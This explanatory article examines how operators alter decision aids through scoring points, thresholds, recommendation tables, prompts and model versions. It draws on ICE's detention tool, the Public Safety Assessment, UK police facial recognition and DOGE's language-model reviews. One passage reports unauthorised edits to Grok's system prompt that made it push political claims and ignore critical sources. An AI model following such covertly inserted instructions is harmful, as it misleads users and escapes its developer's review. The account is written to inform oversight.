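# Deployment settings and overrides in AI decision aids

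## What is a decision aid, and which parts of it does its operator control?

A decision aid is software that scores or classifies a case and recommends an action to an official, who makes the decision. Judges consult these tools when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, parole boards when deciding whether to release prisoners, and child-services workers when deciding which families to investigate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on the tools used in criminal justice, found that most use classical statistics. It identified only one working example of machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

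The developer is whoever designed and tested the tool. The operator is the agency, court or company that runs it and controls its settings. A setting is anything the operator can change after adopting the tool, such as the points that a prior conviction adds, the score at which a case counts as high risk, the table that turns scores into recommendations, a default, or the written instructions to a language model. These changes matter because a tool can be known for its performance in one configuration but used in another under the same name.

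### Two tools that recur

The Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) recommends whether to detain or release each person taken into custody by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests, detains and deports people under immigration law. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) traces the tool to the Schriro Report, a 2009 study for ICE that proposed risk assessment as a remedy for excessive detention. ICE is both the developer and the operator of the RCA. It put the tool into use nationwide by January 2013 and over the following years changed it until it no longer recommended release. Evans and Koulish (2020) made the tool's rules public in *Manipulating Risk*, after reviewing more than 1,700 pages of business rules, training materials and memos that they and their colleagues had sued to obtain.

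The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether a person awaiting trial will miss a court date, face a new arrest, or face a new arrest for a violent offence. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, developed it, and many state and county courts operate it. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that supports courts in using the tool, describes the method. The PSA assigns points for nine factors covering the person's age, current charge and record. The raw totals run from 0 to 7 for missed court, 0 to 13 for any new arrest and 0 to 7 for a violent one, according to Stanford Law School (2019). The software converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the third into a flag that is either present or absent. Each locality writes its own policy for matching these results to conditions of release.

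Both tools add up points by fixed rules, but they are still relevant to more complex systems because most of what an operator controls comes after the score. If a neural network puts the chance of rearrest at 35%, someone still has to decide whether 35% is "high", what follows from "high", and who may override that outcome. Point scores are also easier for outsiders to check, because anyone who has the rules can recompute a result by hand, which is impossible with a model whose weights nobody can interpret. If an operator can change a point score for years without outsiders noticing, there is little reason to expect them to do better with more complex systems.

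### One case, from arrest to recorded decision

Suppose that in 2013 police stop a man for driving without a licence and hand him over to ICE. He has one earlier traffic conviction, from three years before. He lives with his family at a settled address, has a child who is a US citizen, and carries valid government identification. The rules below are those that Evans and Koulish reconstructed for the tool's first version, which was in force until January 2014.

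The case begins with data entry. Officers record the man's immigration history, criminal record and grounds for removal in ICE's databases, and the tool fills in many of its fields from those records. An officer then asks him structured questions, and his answers supply most of the information about flight risk. The officer also checks for illness, disability, pregnancy and other "special vulnerabilities", while the tool checks whether the law requires his detention. A wrong entry appears in the man's own file, where someone could in principle find it. The operator can also change the inputs through its instructions on what counts, and those changes appear in a manual rather than in any case file. In one ICE training scenario, officers learned to give a man who had distanced himself from the gang he belonged to as a teenager the same points as an active member. Courts that use the PSA have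 less freedom to change what counts, because APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) requires them to use the definitions that researchers used to build and test the tool.

The tool then scores the driver. His current low-severity charge adds two points for danger to the public, and his old conviction adds two more. On the separate flight scale, ties to the community subtract points: one for living with family, one for the settled address, two for the citizen child and one for the identification. He ends with 4 for public safety and −5 for flight. ICE headquarters could change all of these values, as well as the severity grade of each criminal offence. Such a change would be recorded, if at all, only in the operator's own records. ICE did keep a spreadsheet of its rules, from which Evans and Koulish counted 19 versions, but the summary that officers print for each person gives the results without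 the method. An outsider would want a settings log, a dated record of every change with its author and reason.

A risk level is a range of scores under one label, and a threshold is the score at which a case moves from one level to the next. In the first version, 0 to 4 points meant a low risk to public safety, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high. For flight risk, −5 or below was low, −4 to 1 medium, and 2 or above high. The driver is at the top of the low range on both scales. If he had left his identification at home, his flight risk would have been medium. Data cannot determine where a threshold should be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative, since a lower threshold catches more people who would offend and more who would not.

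Moving a threshold also does not change the AUC of the underlying score, which is the measure researchers mostly report. The AUC measures how well a score separates people who go on to offend from people who do not, across all possible thresholds; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Readers cannot tell from the AUC whom officials detain. In Fulton County, Georgia, researchers testing the PSA on bookings from 2017 and 2018 found AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65, as APPR's *PSA Research* summarises. Nearly 40% of the people the county held until their cases ended had one of the two lowest scores for missing court.

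The recommendation table turns risk levels, and in some places the criminal charge, into a recommended action. For most people who were not subject to mandatory detention, ICE's first table looked like this:

| Flight risk | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| Medium | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
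| High | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

So the tool recommends the driver's release. Another man with the same record and identification but no fixed address or family support would have a flight score of 3, which is high. The tool would recommend detaining him with a bond, a sum he can pay to leave. It sets the bond by adding the two scores and multiplying by $1,000, which gives $7,000 in his case. "Supervisor to determine" is a referral, an output that leaves the decision to a supervisor without recommending anything. Three of the nine cells are referrals, and ICE could rewrite any cell without changing any score.

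The PSA divides control between the score and the table. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts, in its core requirements, to alter the nine factors, their points or the scaling. Courts write the table themselves. APPR advises that it "should never include detention or financial conditions of release", but lists this advice, along with testing the tool on local data, under best practices, which sites should follow, rather than core requirements, which they must follow. The developer's requirements therefore protect the score but little else. Someone reading a report may not see which parts are fixed and which are local, because software such as the *PSA Scoring App* combines the score with the court's table.

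The ICE officer then marks whether they agree with the recommendation and may add comments. Next, a supervisor opens a screen showing the man's name, age, citizenship, case status, risk levels and recommendation. The supervisor can look up the individual factors but doesn't have to. An override is a final decision that differs from the tool's recommendation, and the supervisor must explain it in a "comments/justification" field. When the tool makes a referral instead of a recommendation, there is nothing to override, so the supervisor can detain or release the man without giving a reason, and no disagreement is recorded. An operator that replaces a recommendation with a referral therefore removes both the possibility of an override and the requirement to explain one.

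Finally, the officer prints a summary for the man's immigration file. The man doesn't receive a copy, and if he contests his detention, the immigration judge doesn't receive one either. ICE's own records can also be incomplete. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in June 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, found that ICE had run no assessment for 33% of the people it detained. It also reports that, where officials had released someone against a recommendation to detain, 190 of 266 sampled records lacked a sufficient justification.

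The override rate is the share of recommendations that officials overrode, and it means little unless the reader knows which kinds of recommendation it counts. In February 2013, ICE supervisors were overriding the tool 25% of the time, including changes from detention with bond to detention without it. The inspector general's figure for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 was 3%, but it covered only releases against a recommendation to detain (11,754 out of 339,478). Because the two figures count different things, they can't be compared to establish a trend.

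### When is an override a good thing?

Many governments rely on the official at the end of this chain. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that prescribe or discuss human oversight, which he defines as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The official sees one case at a time, so if the operator has lowered a threshold, the official sees only a person whose risk level is medium.

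Overrides can also either introduce errors or correct them. In roughly 30% of ICE cases with a charge or conviction for drunk driving, supervisors early on changed the tool's recommendation from detention with bond to detention without bond, and some field offices offered no bond to anyone with such a record. If the tool had judged those people correctly, local practice replaced correct recommendations with wrong ones. But Evans and Koulish also found that the tool, apparently because of a coding error, treated removal charges for violating an order of protection as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had left them off the list. People facing those charges needed a supervisor's override to get a bond from ICE.

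Telling a rescue from a defeat requires knowing what the tool is for. Its intended function is what the operator publicly adopted it to do, stated in testable terms. For the ICE tool, this comes partly from the founding study and partly from promises to outside bodies. ICE's director told Congress in 2013 that the tool would improve "transparency and uniformity" in custody decisions, and US officials told the UN refugee agency that ICE would not detain vulnerable people unless a statute required it. Constitutional law supports the same purpose, since the Supreme Court has accepted civil immigration detention on the grounds of danger and flight. These sources suggest three propositions to test: people who pose little danger and are unlikely to abscond get a recommendation of release, equal risks get equal recommendations in every field office, and vulnerable people are released unless the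 law forbids it. ICE's early figures are evidence against the third, because it detained 63% of the vulnerable people whom no mandatory rule covered. The department's inspector general also measured the tool against its purpose and judged it "not effective in determining which aliens to release" (DHS OIG, 2015).

The documents give conflicting accounts of the tool's purpose. A 2012 set of answers for ICE staff described it as designed to support the agency's enforcement priorities, which is different from measuring risk, and a defender of later changes could cite that description. The operator's statements to legislators, courts and the public are a better guide to the intended function, since they accepted the tool on those terms, but an honest account of that function has to record the conflict. The PSA's intended function is easier to establish because its developer names three outcomes,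 and researchers can check the scores against them.

### Declared and quiet changes

A decision aid's intended function may change over time. Governments change detention policy, sometimes drastically, and an operator may have good reason to revise a threshold. A declared change is one the operator puts on the public record, so that the people it affects can contest it in court or in politics. A quiet change alters decisions without outsiders learning of it, while the tool keeps its name. Declaring a change opens it to challenge, but the change can still be harsh or unlawful.

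Two ICE decisions show the contrast. In July 2025 the agency withdrew bond hearings from all "applicants for admission", a category in which it included people who had entered the country without inspection. It did so in a memo rather than a formal announcement, but the memo, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*, cited the statute ICE relied on, and newspapers reported it within days. Lawsuits followed, and a February 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026) cites a press report from that January that hundreds of judges had rejected the policy. In 2017, by contrast, the department removed the release recommendation from the Risk Classification Assessment. Until Reuters reported the change in June 2018, a lawyer for someone like the driver had no public notice that a low score on both scales no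 longer led to a release recommendation.

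## How do settings change what a decision aid recommends?

An operator can change a tool's recommendations at several stages between the facts of a case and the recommendation an official sees. For example, a hypothetical tool might score 1,000 people awaiting trial from 0 to 10 for their risk of missing court, label everyone who scores 7 or more "high risk", and recommend detaining them. In this example, 150 people are labeled high risk, and 45 of them (30%) would miss court if released.

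### The levers in a points-based tool

Suppose a missed hearing on record adds 2 points. If the operator raises this to 4, people with a missed hearing who had 5 or 6 points become high risk, and nobody else's result changes. If clerks in some districts record missed hearings more diligently than clerks in others, people in those districts will face more of the extra detention. The change also affects the order of cases, since someone who had 5 points can now rank above someone with 6.

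Lowering the threshold doesn't change how people are ranked. Moving it from 7 to 5 adds everyone with 5 or 6 points to the high-risk group, regardless of how they got those points.

Courts using the PSA write their own recommendation table, which can have the same effect as a lower threshold without changing any score or label. If 5 and 6 points count as "medium risk" and the operator writes "detain" in the medium row, the tool recommends detention for the same people the lower threshold would have moved into the high-risk group. The annual statistics would still count 150 high-risk defendants.

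The operator can also remove a recommendation from the tool's options, as ICE did in 2017 when it stopped its tool from recommending release. In the invented court, the 650 people who score below 5 would then all have to receive some other result, although the software would still compute their scores and rank them as well as before.

When the aid refers a case to a supervisor, the effect depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody acts. If the jail holds people until a supervisor signs a release, referring the 650 low scorers means detaining each of them until the supervisor reaches the file. If it releases people unless a supervisor objects, the same referral frees them. Defaults also determine how the aid treats missing information. Under ICE's first rules, a man who had left his identification at home scored the same as a man who had none.

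### Why a validation study can miss a lower threshold

The full figures for the invented court are as follows.

| Score | People | Would miss court | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 5 or 6 | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| 0 to 4 | 650 | 23 | 3.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

With the threshold at 5, the tool flags 350 people as high-risk, of whom 77 (22%) would miss court. Only 16% of the 200 newly flagged people would miss court, about half the rate of the original group, but they get the same label. A judge who has learned from experience that about three in ten high-risk defendants miss court cannot tell from the label that a particular defendant belongs to the newer, safer group.

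The tool now flags 77 of the 100 people who would miss court, up from 45, but it also wrongly flags 273 people, up from 105. The operator can truthfully emphasise the first increase, while a defence lawyer can emphasise the second.

Validation studies, which check whether a tool's scores predict outcomes, usually report the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who would miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who would attend, with a tie counting as half. The invented court has 100 people who would miss court and 900 who would attend, which makes 90,000 pairs. If the three bands in the table serve as the scores, the person who would miss court is in the higher band in 55,839 pairs and in the same band in 24,522. The AUC is therefore (55,839 + 12,261) / 90,000, or about 0.76.

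That calculation doesn't use the threshold. A study that found an AUC of 0.76 before the change would find the same value after it, even though the tool now recommends detaining 200 more people. Rewriting the recommendation table or deleting an output wouldn't change the AUC either. New points might change it, because they reorder cases.

Researchers who have only the labels and not the scores can mistake a change of threshold for an improvement in accuracy. When the threshold falls from 7 to 5, an AUC computed from "high risk" and "not high risk" alone rises from 0.67 to 0.73, though every person's score is the same as before.

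Calibration is a better guide. A tool is calibrated if people fail about as often as their score or label implies. If a tool gives points instead of probabilities, researchers can compare the failure rate under each label with the rate in earlier years. In the invented court, the rate drops from 30% to 22% in the high-risk group and from 6.5% to 3.5% among everyone else. Both rates drop because the 200 people who moved into the high-risk group were safer than those already in it but riskier than those they left behind. An operator could present this as falling risk in both groups, but the overall rate is still 10%, and it would have fallen if defendants had become more reliable.

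The check has to measure failure rates by label, because people with 7 or more points fail at a rate of 30% wherever the threshold is set. It also needs outcomes, and a court that detains most of its high-risk defendants never learns which of them would have returned. The more closely officials follow the tool, the less evidence they have of whether its label still indicates the same risk.

### The value judgement in a threshold

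Where should the threshold be? A standard rule from decision theory answers this once someone has put a cost on each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a person will fail, C_fp the cost of flagging someone who would not have failed, and C_fn the cost of missing someone who would. Flagging the person carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because the flag is wrongful only if they would not have failed. Leaving them alone carries an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

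(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, so the operator should flag only people who are more likely than not to fail. If a miss is four times worse than a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In the invented court, the top group has an average rate of 30%, so the operator should flag that group at the second threshold but not at the first. The operator should not flag the 200 people with 5 or 6 points in either case.

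The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the values that a threshold implies. Lowering the threshold to 5 wrongly flags 168 more people and correctly flags 32 more who would have missed court. Only someone who thinks a missed hearing is more than 5.25 times as bad as detaining a person who would have attended should favor that change. Statistics can provide both counts, but whether the change is justified depends on how bad a missed hearing and a week in jail are, and for whom.

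The rule assumes that p is accurate, that flagging someone prevents the failure, and that a wrongful flag harms everyone equally. The last assumption is plainly false for detention, which harms a single parent more than it harms most people. An operator is also likely to hear more about missed failures than about wrongful flags. When a released defendant disappears, there is a record with an official's name on it, but nobody can identify the detained defendants who would have appeared in court.

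### A police threshold, raised and lowered again

British police went through this exchange in 2024. Officers can compare an image of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software scores how similar the faces are and returns a list of possible matches. It recommends people to investigate, and officers decide whether to pursue them.

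In a facial recognition search, the operator controls how many matches the list can hold and how similar a face must be to appear on it. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the similarity setting in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people whose photographs were not, so any match in the second group was false.

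| Threshold | True match returned | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds less than one more true match per hundred searches and adds about thirty false ones. With no threshold, the software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Like the AUC, that figure is impressive but would be the same whatever threshold the police used. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false matches but creates a gap between groups in missed ones. At that setting, the software returned the true match for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

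*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) uses internal documents to trace how police chiefs responded after learning of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias".

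In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2% of true matches, which suggests that most of the leads the forces lost were false matches. But every test photograph had to be in focus and show the whole face. Blurred footage can lower similarity scores even when the match is right, and the laboratory says the threshold may need to be adjusted for image quality. The forces may therefore have lost real suspects, and the published figures are not enough to determine how many.

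The forces also argued that a false match does little harm because a person checks it, which in the cost rule amounts to claiming that C_fp is small. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the January 2026 arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary in a town more than 100 miles away. Facial recognition had suggested him as a match, and officers had compared the images. He spent ten hours in a cell. The officers' check did not prevent the arrest, though nobody has shown that a higher threshold would have kept him off the list of suggested matches. The length of that list also matters. In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd among the suggested matches.

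A year later, the police inspectorate examined these checks across forces. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and required further enquiries. In a few cases, officers had relied on a match too heavily. The police council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but this is weak reassurance because a person may never learn that a face search led police to them.

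The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office does say that the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If police use such a threshold, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who isn't in the database would return someone else. The government does publish the threshold for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists a threshold of 0.64 for deployments at the port of Holyhead.

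The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was also unaware of the bias at first. Jones (2026), in *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, dates the laboratory's first findings to March 2024. The ICO learned of the bias about twenty months later. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

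In November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", but the police operating it will again choose whether to use those settings.

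### Written instructions and model versions

In an aid built on a language model, the operator can set the points, threshold and table together in a prompt, an instruction in ordinary prose that the model receives with each case. Editing the prompt changes every later answer without any retraining.

The clearest example shows only the mechanism, because it involves a chatbot that does not make recommendations to officials. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by VentureBeat, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed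 xAI's review process.

It was the second such episode that year. In February, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, an xAI engineering lead said an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users noticed both changes because the answers were public and strange. xAI began publishing its prompts after the second episode, but outsiders still could not always trace an answer to its cause. When Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll, The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

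Government officials have steered decisions with prompts too. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia was an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. He wrote a tool to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts, which show that he instructed the model to mark as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, anything that was not "directly supporting patient care".

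The threshold in this tool was the word "directly", and the model had to infer what counted as direct. It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". Lavingia thought one passage of the prompt had probably followed a colleague's complaint that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not contracts it had flagged by mistake. Revising a prompt this way has the same effect as lowering a threshold step by step, but leaves no number to compare.

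The tool also had a default for missing information. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. In one case it marked every field "not found" and still labeled the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support. The contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it. In a companion article, ProPublica reports that he handed over the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that many VA staff could not see who made the final decisions.

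A court has examined an even shorter prompt. DOGE staff member Justin Fox testified that he had pasted descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, into ChatGPT with a standard question. The question began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", according to *Doge chatgpt grants canceled*, a news report on the judge's opinion. The administration had ordered agencies to stop supporting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.

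The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and because the answer had to begin with yes or no, the model could not refer a doubtful grant to a person. The Miami Herald reports testimony that the employee had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. According to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation involved in the litigation, the flagged projects included studies of ancient Jewish texts and of the plastics industry. The agency's acting chair objected that many of the explanations mischaracterised the grants, but DOGE overruled him, and the government ended more than 1,400 grants.

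In May 2026 Judge McMahon held the cancellations unconstitutional. PBS reports that she found the government had discriminated based on viewpoint and that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants. A more careful prompt would not have fixed either problem. The case does show that a court can examine a prompt line by line once litigation forces its disclosure.

The model is also a setting. Lavingia used an older one because the VA already had a contract for it. The police database ran version 5.5 of its face-matching software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update, and the vendor says the upgrades in between reduced bias significantly. An upgrade can also change how much officials use a tool. Wilding reports that after the Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021, its tests produced seven times as many correct matches, and police searches rose from nearly 20,000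 that year to 85,000 in 2022.

A new software version can change the effect of a threshold even if the number stays the same. The National Physical Laboratory warns that similarity scores depend on the algorithm, so thresholds for different algorithms can't be compared directly. The scales may also differ. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser describes tests of a different company's software at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, with no significant differences between demographic groups at the two higher ones. An operator that replaces its algorithm but keeps the old threshold may therefore be applying a stricter or looser standard, and a settings log that omits the model version would not show the change.

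## How did the US immigration detention tool stop recommending release?

ICE removed the release recommendation from its Risk Classification Assessment in June 2017, but by then few people could get one. ICE had already revised the points, thresholds and recommendation table in January 2014 and February 2015, under the Obama administration, which had introduced the tool to limit detention. Evans and Koulish reconstructed those two revisions from ICE's own rules, but had only a press report for the 2017 change.

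### The first version

ICE had promised a tool that would base detention on risk and spare vulnerable people. Four modules fed into each recommendation.

The first covered eleven vulnerabilities, including illness, pregnancy, sole care of a dependant, and a history of torture or trafficking. If a person had one of these, the tool could not recommend detention unless the person was subject to mandatory detention or had returned after an earlier removal. Instead, it recommended release if both risks were low and otherwise referred the case to a supervisor. This gave limited protection because the supervisor could still detain the person. In its training materials, ICE described a man with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney problems whose officer recommended release, but told trainees that similar cases could end differently.

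The second module automatically determined whether the law required detention. It checked the immigration charges ICE had filed but not the person's convictions, so a conviction that could require detention counted only if ICE also cited it as a ground for removal. In 2013, ICE set the module to recommend detention without bond for everyone in expedited removal, a fast procedure with no hearing before an immigration judge.

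The third module scored danger to the public. The charge or conviction that brought someone to ICE's attention added 2, 4, 6 or 7 points depending on its severity, and the worst earlier conviction added fewer points the older it was. ICE graded drunk driving and domestic violence as low severity, yet a charge for either added 7 points, as many as intentional homicide, even without a conviction. Suspected gang membership also added 7 points, and any one of these made a person a medium risk.

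The fourth module scored flight risk. A final removal order with no appeal pending added 5 points, usually enough for a high-risk rating, while having once fled a removal order added only 1. Each tie to the community subtracted only a point or two, so a person needed several to be rated low risk.

The tool therefore rarely recommended release, even at the start. In February 2013, just after the national rollout, it recommended release for 0.8% of the people it processed, a group that included those subject to mandatory detention. Supervisors released 10%.

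### One drug conviction under two versions

Suppose ICE arrests a woman whose only conviction, from two years ago, is for possessing cocaine. She lives with her family at a settled address, has a child who is a US citizen, carries valid identification and has a lawyer. ICE charges her with entering the country unlawfully and doesn't cite the drug offence, so the mandatory detention module doesn't flag her. Her ties lower her flight score by 6 points, and her record of drug use raises it by 1, leaving her at −5, just inside the low range.

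Under the first version, drug possession was a low-severity offence worth 2 points, and a low public safety risk meant 4 points or fewer, so the tool would recommend her release.

In January 2014 ICE raised possession of any drug except marijuana to moderate severity, worth 4 points. It also lowered the maximum score for a low public safety risk from 4 to 3. The woman became a medium risk, and the tool would now refer her case to a supervisor, who could detain her without explaining why.

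With only one of the changes, she would have had either 4 points under the old ceiling or 2 points under the new one, and the tool would still have rated her a low risk and recommended release. Someone who checked the changes one at a time would have missed their combined effect on her.

Nothing in the records suggests that ICE had learned anything new about people like her. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the tool's factors and weights and the evidence for the changes, but received neither. The reason given in a memo to field offices was that the revision would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions supervisors were already making, so that they would override it less often.

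### The thresholds and the table, version by version

ICE moved the thresholds for both kinds of risk.

| In force from | Public safety: low / medium / high | Flight: low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 0–4 / 5–11 / 12 or more | −5 or less / −4 to 1 / 2 or more |
| January 2014 | 0–3 / 4–8 / 9 or more | −2 or less / −1 to 2 / 3 or more |
| February 2015 | 0–3 / 4–8 / 9 or more | 1 or less / 2 to 8 / 9 or more |

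It also rewrote the recommendation table. The versions below applied to people who were not subject to mandatory detention and whom the officer had not marked as vulnerable. "Detain" means detention without bond.

| Public safety risk | Flight risk | July 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
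| Low | High | Detain with bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Detain with bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Detain with bond | Detain | Detain |

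The number of combinations that led to detention without bond rose from none to two and then to five. The outcome for one combination is uncertain, because Evans and Koulish write in one passage as if every medium public safety risk led to detention from 2015, while their table still shows a referral for people with a low flight risk, such as the woman with the drug conviction.

The January 2014 revision also helped some people. Petty larceny and illegal re-entry fell from 4 points to 2, and suspected gang membership fell from 7 to 5. Living with family, having a settled address, and having a citizen spouse or child now each took 3 points off the flight score. The threshold for a low flight risk also became easier to meet, so more people qualified. The tool now recommended release for someone with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk, where the first version had made a referral.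 Overall, the revision was stricter for people with criminal records and more lenient for people with families and clean records, as ICE said it intended.

### February 2015: the date of entry

In November 2014 President Obama announced new priorities for immigration enforcement, which focused on serious offenders and recent arrivals. ICE revised the tool to match. According to ICE's guide to the revision, the tool would usually recommend detention for felons and suspected gang members, a referral or detention for people who had entered since the start of 2014, and release for people who were not a priority.

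The largest change was to flight risk. Entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 were enough for a high-risk rating. The community ties that still counted could subtract at most 6 points, so these recent entrants scored at least 8, the top of the medium range, and could never be rated low risk. The tool also stopped counting a history of absconding and signs of commitment to the legal process, such as having a lawyer or a pending application.

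The new rules could produce perverse results. For example, a man who entered in 2005, received a removal order in 2012 and stayed would have 1 point, making him a low flight risk, while a woman who crossed the border in February 2014 to seek asylum would start with 14.

The same revision ended bond recommendations for everyone. Without a bond from ICE, a detained person has to ask an immigration judge for a hearing, which can take weeks. Supervisors could still set a bond, but now only by overriding the tool's recommendation or when the tool referred the decision to them.

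ICE also tightened some of the public safety rules. It raised the score for suspected gang membership to 9 points, enough by itself to produce a high risk rating and a recommendation to detain. It also added drug distribution and weapons offences to those worth 7 points, which already included drunk driving and domestic violence.

Traffic offences, by contrast, dropped to zero points. The tool's treatment of the driver from the first section, who had two such offences, changed twice. His 4 points made him a low risk under the first version and a medium risk from January 2014, so his recommendation went from release to a referral. From February 2015 he had no points, and the tool would have recommended his release again. ICE also required a field office director's approval before a supervisor could detain someone solely for abusing a visa.

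### June 2017: no more release

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) traces the final step through the records of ICE's New York field office. In February 2017 John Kelly, then secretary of homeland security, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's record or risk. That month, New York supervisors began detaining more low-risk people whom the tool had recommended releasing. In June, version 6.4 of the tool stopped recommending release.

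It is unclear what the tool did instead of recommending release. Koulish and Evans believe that it either referred these cases to a supervisor or recommended detention with a high bond. Their own figures show no bond recommendations in New York after 2015, which is evidence against the second possibility.

If ICE left the other rules as they were, the change stopped the tool from recommending release for the driver but made no difference to the woman with the drug conviction, because the tool had been sending cases like hers to a supervisor since January 2014.

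### What happened to people in New York

The New York records cover 33,413 cases from 2013 to mid-July 2019, in New York City and nine nearby counties. About a third of the cases involved people subject to mandatory detention. For the rest, Koulish and Evans report 20,442 recommendations and 20,475 final decisions. The table gives both totals because they differ slightly in each year from 2016.

| Year | Release recommended | Final decisions | Released | Detained with bond | Detained without bond |
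|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 61 of 5,159 (1.2%) | 5,159 | 960 (18.6%) | 1,112 (21.6%) | 3,087 (59.8%) |
| 2014 | 292 of 3,920 (7.4%) | 3,920 | 1,025 (26.1%) | 559 (14.3%) | 2,336 (59.6%) |
| 2015 | 80 of 1,926 (4.2%) | 1,926 | 116 (6.0%) | 45 (2.3%) | 1,765 (91.6%) |
| 2016 | 83 of 1,524 (5.4%) | 1,532 | 84 (5.5%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1,447 (94.5%) |
| 2017 | 148 of 2,969 (5.0%) | 2,994 | 73 (2.4%) | 4 (0.1%) | 2,917 (97.4%) |
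| 2018 | 0 of 3,288 (0%) | 3,295 | 51 (1.5%) | 1 (0.0%) | 3,243 (98.4%) |
| 2019, to July | 5 of 1,656 (0.3%) | 1,649 | 37 (2.2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1,611 (97.7%) |

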